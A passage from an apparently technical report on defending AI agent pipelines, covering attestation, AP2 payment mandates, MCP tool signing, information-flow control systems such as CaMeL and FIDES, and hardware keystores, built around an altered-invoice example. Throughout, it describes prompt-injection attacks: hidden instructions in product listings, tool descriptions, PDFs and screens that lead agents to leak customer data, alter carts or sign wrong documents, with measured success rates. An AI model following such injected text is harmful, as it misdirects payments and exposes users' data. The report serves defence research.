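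The newer B200 GPUs do better when configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same server with and without protection. Protection reduced performance by about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system, but by 30% to 40% with standard inference software at its usual settings. They attribute the remaining loss to a fixed delay on each operation that involves the main processor, which matters less in large batches, and to the encryption of data exchanged between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low figure, but they also published the 30% to 40% result.

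Pipelines may also lose time if several agents with different models share a GPU. The H100 benchmark paper cites earlier work in which swapping models took longer in protected mode. Even so, a company with the budget for four checkers can probably afford to run them in protected mode, so expense is no longer a strong argument against attestation.

### Attackers who can open the server

The evidence can be trusted only if no one extracts the secret in the processor. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and worked out secret keys from patterns in the encrypted traffic. These included keys that sign attestation reports, so the researchers could produce valid reports for machines with no protection. Other teams had published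 similar attacks on older types of memory shortly before. Intel and AMD do not promise that their protected modes will withstand such physical attacks.

A criminal who sends altered invoices will rarely have access to the server, but the outside firm does, and the firm is the party the company wanted to check. Renting servers from a large cloud provider would make cheating harder for the firm, but only if the verifier also checks that the certificate belongs to one of the provider's machines. Otherwise the firm could extract a key from a processor in its own office and use it to sign reports about any machine.

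Attestation gives good evidence that a remote intruder has not replaced the software, but weaker evidence against tampering by a determined operator with physical access.

### Signed model files and tool definitions

Model signing lets users detect changes to a model's files before loading them. The publisher hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If one weight changes on the way to the user, the hash of its file no longer matches the one in the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

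RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* repeats a security vendor's advice to hash model weights and to watch for unusual behaviour while the model runs. Hashing cannot replace monitoring, because if someone trained a hidden weakness into the model before the publisher signed it, the signed files will contain it.

A tool definition is much smaller than a model, but it is easier to change. An MCP server sends the agent's software the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a list of arguments. The description goes into the model's context, so an attacker can use it for prompt injection. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) lists several attacks that researchers have found in MCP. In tool poisoning, the description contains hidden instructions. In a rug pull, a server offers a harmless tool and changes it after users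 have approved it.

The company can prevent a rug pull by hashing the complete definition when it approves the tool:

h = H(name ‖ description ‖ arguments)

If a security officer signs h, the hash of a tool's definition, the agent's software can refuse any definition with a different hash, even if the server signs nothing. The November 2025 version of the MCP specification has no standard signature for tool definitions, so it leaves this check to the developer. It requires clients to treat a tool's annotations about its behaviour as untrusted unless the tool comes from a trusted server.

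The signed hash does not cover the tool's code, so the register tool could keep the same description and start returning the attacker's account number for the paper merchant. To detect changed code, the company would need a remote attestation from the tool's server. Attestation would still not help if somebody had edited the register and left the code unchanged.

### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026, deals with the user's consent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart, from a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The user can approve the finished cart in person, or set limits in advance and let the agent buy later.

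Suppose the clerk wants an agent to buy twenty boxes of paper from the paper merchant for at most €600, while she does something else. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates that contain her limits and the agent's public key. A screen that no language model controls shows her the limits, and she authorizes both mandates.
2. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the finished checkout, c.
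3. The agent's software computes h = H(c) and puts it in a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Each closed mandate also contains a hash that ties it to the open one. The software signs both with the agent's private key.
4. The credential provider, which is similar to a digital wallet, checks the signatures and the payment limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant compares h with the hash of the checkout it signed and checks the limits on the order. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.

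If an attacker attaches the payment to another cart, the hashes no longer match. An attacker who steals an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. AP2 also requires the merchant to use a signature scheme with built-in randomness, or add random data to the checkout, so that someone who sees only the hash h can't identify the cart by hashing likely ones.

Both A2A and AP2 distinguish between steps that are mandatory, recommended and optional:

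| Step | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt connections in production | Both agents (A2A) | Mandatory |
| Authenticate every request | The agent that receives it (A2A) | Mandatory |
| Sign the Agent Card | The agent's operator (A2A) | Optional |
| Verify a signature on the card | The agent's client (A2A) | Recommended |
| Refuse expired and revoked keys when verifying a card | The agent's client (A2A) | Mandatory |
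| Verify mandates in ordinary code, without a language model | Every party that checks them (AP2) | Mandatory |
| Match the mandate to the signed checkout | Merchant (AP2) | Mandatory |
| Check the user's limits, if there are open mandates | Merchant, credential provider and any card network (AP2) | Mandatory |
| Check that the credential is for this checkout | Payment processor (AP2) | Mandatory |
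| Reject overlapping purchases under one open mandate | Credential provider, card network or payment processor (AP2) | Optional |

The last row leaves a gap because AP2 in effect relies on the agent not to equivocate. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until the agent has a signed rejection of the previous attempt. But a dishonest agent can ignore this rule, and the parties that could catch it are not required to do so.

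AP2's current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so a planner has no standard way to pass the clerk's mandate to a payer. According to Eco, AP2 also does not establish who the agent is. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does that by adding a signed identity to the agent's web requests. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, argues that the industry needs a shared standard for identity, consent and delegation to avoid incompatible schemes.

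### Valid mandates for manipulated purchases

Several teams have attacked AP2 by changing what the agent reads, without breaking any signature. The earliest red-team study, *Whispers of Wealth*, reports attacks in which the mandates stayed valid throughout. In one, a shopping agent was asked for basketball shoes, and a product's description contained an instruction to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, and in none of ten without the instruction. In another, the user typed the malicious text, and the agent revealed a different customer's data in two of ten trials.

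Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test on version 0.2 in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They used the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use or will move to. Their attacker is a merchant who controls the text and order of its product listings and the contents of the carts it signs, but not the user's request, the wallet or the model.

| Attack | What the listing does | Success |
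|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to change the cart, for instance by adding an item | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued | 73.3% of 90 trials |

These figures come from an attacker who had practised. With the attacker's first wording, Vault Whisper worked only 32% of the time and Branded Whisper 14%. A user who read the cart before signing might also notice an extra item. She would be less likely to notice a Selection Whisper, because the cart contains a real product at its advertised price and she may never learn that the cheaper one was still available.

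AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and states that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers". The limits in the mandates are meant to contain the damage.

Louck and colleagues tested this by applying AP2's checks to carts that false claims had corrupted. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the payment. A spending limit equal to the advertised price stopped all 534 inflated prices, but the spending limit stopped none of the 597 carts with an added item, because the total had not changed. So the limits work against the particular harms they cover, if someone sets them. AP2 comes with two sample agents, and the one for purchases with the user present sets no limits. AP2's software also accepts an empty list of limits.

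The researchers also propose a defence, A-VIP, which runs outside the model. It records every product and price that the agent saw and rejects any cart that does not match the record. For wallet lookups, it takes the customer's identity from the login session and does not let the agent name a customer. These checks stop Vault and Branded Whispers without blocking legitimate purchases, but they accepted all 68 carts from successful Selection Whispers.

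For those, A-VIP asks the user to confirm if she has not set a budget and the agent picks something that costs more than the cheapest match. This check flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that had no budget, and none of the 8 that had one. With a budget of €600, the clerk would therefore get no warning if a false claim persuaded her agent to buy paper at €29 a box when suitable paper cost €20.

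Aviv and colleagues studied the protocol more systematically and catalogued 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so they demonstrated their attacks on a system they built themselves. They too point out that AP2 does not protect the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that shape the cart.

### The same model on a different page

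Remote attestation doesn't close this gap, because the report describes only what the machine loaded before the listing arrived.

Louck and colleagues tested Google's consumer assistant by having it read a web page with two products and recommend one. On the plain page, it never chose the more expensive product in 12 trials. When they added a sentence claiming that the cheaper product had been retired and replaced by the other, the assistant recommended the expensive one in all 12. If the assistant had been running on attested hardware, its answers for both pages could have come with the same valid attestation report. When the researchers pasted the sentence into the chat instead, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials, so the sentence's effect depended on how it reached the model.

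The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. A more expensive version of the assistant was no more consistent. In one of 13 trials, it identified the page as a test of prompt injection, but it followed the false claim in 11 of the other 12.

It still helps to know which model is running, because models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Selection Whispers succeeded 1.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 41.1% against GPT-5.5, and between 23.3% and 73.3% against seventeen Google models. The lowest Google rate was for the default model in AP2's sample agents and the highest was for its successor, so a routine upgrade could triple the risk. Louck and colleagues complain that buyers currently have no way to specify or verify resistance to these attacks. Attestation could partly solve this. If the outside firm proved which model it was running, the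 company could look up that model's test results and refuse to use the firm after an upgrade to an untested model.

### Revocation and liability

Defenders of attestation can accept all this and reply that its main purpose is accountability. Signatures in human organisations show whom to dismiss or sue for a bad decision, even though they don't prevent one. Google's announcement, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, presents signed mandates as a way to determine who is responsible for fraud and errors. PayPal likewise describes them as evidence that merchants can use in disputes.

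Revocation is the more immediate benefit. If each agent has its own key, the company can shut out one compromised checker and keep the others running. A2A requires recipients to reject revoked keys when they verify a card, but it encourages them to cache cards, so software that verifies a card only when downloading it may trust a revoked key until the next download. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the compromise. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, and recommends making them easy to withdraw.

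Accountability also depends on who holds the signing keys. A private key should never be in the model's context, where injected text could cause the model to reveal it. A separate program or a secure chip can hold the key and sign on request. With remote attestation, a key server can release an agent's key only to a machine whose attestation report shows the approved software. An operator who installs different software then loses the ability to sign, but a manipulated agent can still sign because its software has not changed.

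AP2 specifies how to check the evidence in a dispute. The investigator recomputes the hash of the signed checkout, verifies both mandates again and matches each one with its receipt. This evidence would be strong against a merchant who charged for a different cart or a customer who falsely denied a purchase. The specification does not cover how to decide the dispute or how long to keep the records.

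It is much weaker against a merchant who lied in a product description. The mandates would show that the clerk allowed up to €600, that the merchant offered the paper at €29 a box and that her agent accepted. They would not contain the false claim that the cheaper paper had been discontinued. A-VIP's record includes the products and prices but also leaves out the wording. To hold the merchant responsible, someone would need a signed copy of the whole page as the agent read it.

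In the invoice example, the attacker has no key. Every signature belongs to the company, its bank or the outside firm, so the record identifies only other victims. The record could still help the company recover its money if the contract makes the outside firm liable for approving a wrong account. Revoking the checker's key would achieve little, because the checker ran the promised model on the promised software, and a replacement with the same model would probably approve the same invoice.

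## The case for tracking untrusted data through the pipeline

The attacker's account number passes from the PDF to the reader, then the checker, then the payer. When it arrives, nothing shows the payer that it came from a file an outsider could have altered. Supporters of information-flow control would have the file tool label the number when reading it, and have ordinary code carry the label through every later step. That code would check the label before any payment, so an outsider's text could not determine where the money goes, even if every model in the pipeline treats the invoice as genuine.

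Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's permission system refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content. Information-flow control goes further by computing a label for everything a model writes, including paraphrases that share no words with the source. This matters because, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a text can do harm through its influence on the agent even if its content looks harmless.

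### Labels, joins and the rule for actions

Dorothy Denning published the underlying theory in 1976, long before language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. Every piece of data has a label from an ordered set called a lattice. The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. The order means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. When a program or model combines data, the result gets the join of the labels, written ⊔:

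T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

If the reader writes a report from the clerk's request and the PDF, the report is untrusted, however the reader words it.

A label can also list the people who might have written the data. The join is the union of the lists, since anyone who could influence a source could influence the result. For confidentiality, the label lists who may read the data, and the join is the intersection. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one file and Ben, Cem and Dana may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both. Rajagopalan and Rao compare their policy intersection to such lattices, although their intersection limits what an agent may do and does not track what influenced the agent.

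Suppose an agent wants to make a consequential tool call, such as a payment. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to make the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. The call may go ahead only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

so a single untrusted input is enough to block it. Developers can relax the rule for some arguments. For example, they may require a trusted recipient for an email but allow untrusted text in its body.

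An ordinary agent does badly under this rule because it keeps everything in one context. Once it has opened an invoice, everything it writes is untrusted, so it can't pay anybody. When Costa and colleagues added the checks to a simple GPT-4o agent, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. The later designs therefore try to keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

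### CaMeL writes the program first

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which plans and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but cannot call tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, adds labels to this arrangement. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
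2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a fixed structure.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a record of its sources and of who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a short policy function inspects the arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

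For the paper merchant's invoice, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_file("paper_merchant.pdf")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The hidden text may fool the quarantined model completely, but it can't add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything opened the PDF. The hidden text can only change the values in `details`. Separating the two models still wouldn't protect the money, since the program would run as written with those values and pay the attacker.

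The labels stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for bank transfers:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that may come from an untrusted source. Both values in the example come from the PDF, so the interpreter refuses the transfer. It would also refuse a payment based on the merchant's genuine invoice, because the rule depends on where the number came from, not on whether it is correct.

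### Matching the account to the register

To pay genuine invoices, the program could look up the merchant in the supplier register and use the account listed there. But the clerk asked the pipeline to pay the week's invoices without naming the merchant, so the merchant's name also comes from a PDF. If she had named the merchant in her request, the lookup would depend only on trusted data. Under the rule that Costa and colleagues use, a tool's result is labeled with the join of the labels of its arguments and of the data it read. A lookup with an untrusted name therefore returns an untrusted account, even if every entry in the register is correct. The rule is reasonable because an attacker who can choose the name can choose which supplier gets paid.

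The company needs an exception, which the literature calls endorsement: a policy lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. In the invoice pipeline, ordinary code could endorse the account and amount for one payment if

- the account on the invoice is the one in the register for that supplier, and
- the amount matches an unpaid purchase order from the same supplier.

The attacker's number is not in the register, so it stays untrusted and the payment fails. The genuine invoice passes both checks. An attacker could still influence which open order the company pays next. With 40 open orders, that choice carries at most about 5.3 bits of information (log₂ 40), and none of the options sends money to a new account.

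### FIDES plans one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, also uses a quarantined model, but its planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might see an email's trusted fields in full and a name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text. It can then do one of three things with the variable:

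- pass it to a tool without reading it
- have the quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable
- inspect it, which makes the planner's own context untrusted.

FIDES also labels each answer with its type. The types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers, to choices from a fixed list, to free text. A policy may let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no, because it gives an attacker only one bit of influence. Suppose a user wants the agent to schedule any meeting that her emails request. The quarantined model returns a yes or no for whether there is a request, and the planner reads that answer. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing the contents.

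Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The last four columns show how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
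| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text from the planner stopped most of the attacks, and the checks stopped the rest. In banking, however, FIDES with checks completed barely half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, and no label checks, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Much of the loss with GPT-4o therefore came from that model's trouble with the variables.

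The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company wouldn't know the attacks in advance. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because amounts counted as trusted. But whoever sends a transfer chooses its amount, so an attacker might have triggered the change deliberately.

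The reported results for CaMeL vary. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such defences reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49. In 22 others, the program it generated did not do what the user wanted, and in most of the remaining 26, the policies blocked a harmless program. A stronger planner would probably reduce the 22 failures, but the blocked programs would need different plans, better labels or exceptions.

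### When the next step depends on the text

CaMeL's method works well when the steps don't depend on what the documents contain. It has trouble with a request such as "follow the instructions in the merchant's email", because the planner would have to read the email to know the steps. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 10% or less in the other two areas.

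*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the privileged model get information from untrusted text only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. These values can't contain instructions because they can't hold a sentence. The paper also allows lists of such values, but limits their length so that nobody can spell out a message in numbers. In its shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the privileged model sees only the median scores.

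Their bug-fixing agent needs a more complicated scheme. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, chosen from a list, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that has not seen the report uses these to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, returns only the number of the best plan.

| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
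|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not reduce performance on tasks where a few numbers or time slots captured everything the agent needed, but it made agents worse at fixing bugs, because the wording of a bug report often contains the clue to the problem.

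Types alone would not protect the invoice payment. An account number is an integer, so the attacker's number could pass to the privileged model as easily as the merchant's. Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent deception by false information. The pipeline would still need a label on the number and a rule about what it may influence.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tests CaMeL on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to write the whole program without seeing the screen, so it includes a branch for every situation it can predict. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many because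 it calls the planner again at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack on the branches, which they call branch steering. A program may contain a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice and get the agent to click on it. The attacker adds no instruction and only triggers a step that the planner already wrote. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code or asking a second model did not reliably prevent this. Labels are difficult to use here because a policy cannot determine a click's effect from its coordinates. In the invoice pipeline, a branch such as "if the supplier has changed banks, use the new account" would allow the same attack, unless the payment itself still required a trusted account.

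Software can also check a program written in advance before it runs. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts CaMeL's program into a diagram of possible states, labels the data in each state, and uses a model checker to search every path for a violation. If it finds one, it sends the path back to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. A company could require a supplier register lookup before payment on every path, and it would learn of a missing lookup before the agent opened any invoices.

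CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. Others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL's checks at each call are still necessary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as exceptions and types that can change during a run make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

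### Labels that spread too far

Nobody can yet reliably determine which parts of its input a model used. The safe assumption is that it used all of them, so the output gets the join of all the input labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that this leads to a "label explosion", in which everything carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. If one quarantined model reads forty invoices together, each account number it reports will be labeled with forty suppliers as possible authors. Reading each invoice in a separate call avoids this but requires more calls.

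Some researchers try to compute narrower labels. In one method that Costa and colleagues describe, a program looks for the messages that influenced a response and has the model rewrite the response from those alone, so the new response depends only on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how removing or altering an input changes the agent's actions, or studying the model's internals. Such estimates would be useful, but one that misses an untrusted input's influence would label untrusted data as trusted.

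*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) looks for influence that simple labels miss, such as when untrusted data is reworded, affects the agent's decisions or stays in memory between sessions. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, its system, NeuroTaint, was substantially better than FIDES at finding flows from sources to sensitive actions. NeuroTaint works offline, so it could show an auditor how the attacker's number reached the bank, but it would not have stopped the transfer.

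*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels, so a summary inherits the restrictions of all the records used to produce it. It also adds a separate model that compares the outgoing text with those records to catch private information in paraphrases or coded references. The labels ensure that this model receives every record that might matter, but a model still makes the final judgment.

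Finer labels help too, because one document can contain claims that deserve different amounts of trust. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a restaurant that writes a false platform rating into the tags it controls. The restaurant may use those tags to describe its own food, but it has no authority over the platform's ratings. Similarly, the altered invoice states that the company's finance office has approved the new account, but a supplier has no authority to confirm that office's approval.

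PIPES uses a language model to flag such claims, based on who controls each field and what that field should contain. It reduced the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 84.7% to 2.3%, even though the attacker received feedback from the defence after every attempt. Ordinary tasks succeeded 92.5% of the time with PIPES and 90.6% without it. The drop in attack success is a strong measured result, but not a guarantee, because a model decides what to flag.

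### Asking the user

When the rules block a legitimate action, the system can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that lost tasks should therefore be counted differently. Commercial agents often ask for approval before every consequential action, while researchers usually test FIDES and CaMeL without any approvals. A fairer comparison counts how many approvals each agent needs.

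Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and policies and searches for a plan that complies with them. The table shows results on AgentDojo with the o3-mini model.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
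| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Fewer approval requests matter for security as well as convenience, because people who see too many start approving them without reading.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is convenient for a harmless email but risky for a PDF. The altered invoice looks normal on screen, so the clerk might endorse it, and the hidden text would then enter the planner's context as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will catch malicious requests, and leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

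The clerk handling the invoice should approve a specific value and see where it came from. A useful approval request would show her that the new account appears only in the PDF and that the register lists a different one. She could then phone the merchant at a number the company already has.

### Signing the labels

Labels need no signatures inside one program, because the interpreter keeps them in memory that the models cannot change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that handles them among the components that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold. But in a pipeline, the reader may run on one server, the payer on another, and the checker at an outside firm. Anyone who relays the attacker's number could change its label from "untrusted, from a PDF" to "trusted, from the supplier register", and the payer's check would pass.

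Signatures can prevent a relay from changing a label or moving it to another value or payment, if the program that assigns the label signs it together with the value, its source and the job number. Peh's fences use signatures in much the same way. Rajagopalan and Rao already sign an instruction together with its permissions, so adding a label would be a small extension.

The signature does not prevent the outside firm from signing a false label of its own. The payer's software should therefore join the label it receives with the level of trust that the company gives the sender:

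ℓ = ℓ(claimed) ⊔ ℓ(sender)

If labels list possible authors, this adds the firm to the list. The firm could still leave the attacker off, but it can't make data look more trustworthy than the firm itself.

Under this rule, everything from an untrusted firm is untrusted, even an account that its checker copied correctly from the company's register. The register can solve this by signing its entries. The checker forwards the signed entry unchanged, and the payer checks the register's signature itself. This works only for exact copies, so the checker should send the account as a separate signed field alongside its written report. Remote attestation could also help by giving the company evidence that the firm runs an approved tracking program, which would give it more reason to trust the firm's labels.

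Signatures can also improve the labels on documents from outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that software documentation signed by a known maintainer might justify a narrower label, if a policy authorises the extra trust. If the paper merchant signed its invoices, the file tool could label them "written by the paper merchant". The company would still have to decide whether a signed invoice is enough reason to change the account in its register.

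## What a signature is worth when the signing agent has been manipulated

The file tool can safely sign a label for an invoice's text because it is ordinary code and never follows instructions in the text. The planner, the reader and the checker are language models, and the software around them signs whatever they output, even after hidden text has manipulated them.

### Loyal generals and fooled agents

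Lamport and colleagues call a general loyal if he correctly executes his algorithm. Traitors can send a loyal lieutenant any number of lies, but he only stores, counts or compares them, and no message changes the steps he follows. A language model doesn't have this protection. When a model reads an invoice, the text can change both what the model reports and what it does next.

It is therefore hard to say whether a manipulated agent is loyal. It runs the right software with the right key, as a loyal participant would. But Lamport and colleagues count even a perfectly good processor as faulty if its operator is trying to disrupt the system, and an attacker who uses a PDF to steer the reader agent is in a similar position to that operator.

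The payment is unprotected whether the manipulated reader counts as loyal or as a traitor. Suppose the reader sends the checker and the payer a signed message with the attacker's account number. If the reader is loyal, condition IC2 requires every loyal recipient to accept that number. If the reader is a traitor, IC1 requires only that all loyal recipients accept the same number, which may be the attacker's. Assumption A4 says only that a loyal general's signature cannot be forged, and no signature has been forged here.

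Lamport and colleagues also wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They did not try to define a bad plan, but relied on majority voting. A few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan is clearly bad. This argument holds only if several generals have each observed the enemy. In the invoice pipeline, only the reader has seen the PDF, so there are no other observations to outvote its own. Adding readers would help only if the hidden text did not fool them all.

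### A valid signature without a forgery

The standard definition of a secure signature, which Leong (2026) applies to HMAC tags in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gives the attacker a generous advantage. He may ask the signer to sign any messages he likes. Let Q be the set of messages that the signer has signed. The attacker succeeds only if he produces a message M and a signature σ such that

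Verify(M, σ) = true and M ∉ Q

Cryptographers call a service that signs messages on request a signing oracle. A good signature scheme stays secure even when the attacker can use one, but the definition of forgery excludes every message in Q, the set of messages the oracle has signed.

A manipulated agent works much like a signing oracle. If I stands for its instructions, D for the data, A for the attacker's text and K for the agent's private key, then the agent's software computes

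M = LLM(I, D + A)

σ = Sign(M, K)

and M joins Q. The attacker never sees K. To get a signature on a particular message, he needs to find some text A that makes the model write it. The difficulty depends on the model and on the format of its messages, so a longer key would not make it any harder.

Some of what a signature normally guarantees survives this attack:

| Claim | Does it still hold if the signing agent was manipulated? |
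|---|---|
| The clerk's original request is unchanged | Yes |
| Nobody changed the agent's message after it was signed | Yes |
| The message grants no permission that the clerk's request lacked | Yes, if a program checks it against the request's policy |
| The derived prompt carries out the clerk's request | Not necessarily |
| The reader's report matches the genuine invoice | Not necessarily |
| The checker looked up the account | Only if the register signed its answer |

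The clerk's request is safe because her session's software signed it before any agent opened the PDF. An investigator can later compare it with the derived prompt to see where they differ. A program can make this comparison only for parts of the request that have an exact form, such as a spending limit.

Some recent designs assume this limit. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the program that runs the agent signs the exact output it releases, and the agent itself may be malicious. The signature is evidence of which output was released, but not that the output was correct. *CONTINUITY* (2026) assumes that an attacker may get a component to sign an invalid record with the component's own key. It treats a model's proposed action only as data until an ordinary program has approved it.

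### A key that never leaves its chip

Companies often protect signing keys with a hardware keystore, a chip that signs on request but never reveals the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) tests whether this protects an agent that reads untrusted documents. Sambrook and Sovio gave three models access to a keystore, usually emulated in software, and hid instructions in the files the models had to read.

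In 72 trials, the hidden text was an instruction to sign a substitute document, and 22.2% of these attacks succeeded. In another 36 trials, it was an instruction to produce an extra signature before the main task, and 5.6% succeeded. The key stayed in the keystore every time. The keystore prevented theft of the key, which succeeded in 22.2% of 36 trials when the key was in an ordinary file. These rates are weak evidence about normal use, because the system prompt required the agents to follow all instructions. Sambrook and Sovio also left out a fourth model that obeyed the hidden text in only one of 48 trials.

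Their main defence is for the operator to register the hash of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything. The system then refuses to sign a document with any other hash. The agent may still be fooled, but with this check in place, none of the 108 attempts to obtain a wrong signature succeeded.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest doing the same for payments, by committing to the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The invoice pipeline could take these from the purchase order and the supplier register, though new suppliers would pose the usual difficulty.

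If the operator can't name the document in advance, the system asks a person to approve each signature. Sambrook and Sovio also tried having a second model judge whether the document fitted the user's request. When the user had asked for `contract.txt`, the judge blocked the substitution of `appendix_b.txt` in all 60 trials. When they renamed the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge blocked it in none of 60 trials. An attacker can choose the file name, so the judge can't reliably replace a person or a registered hash.

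### The compiler and the billing file

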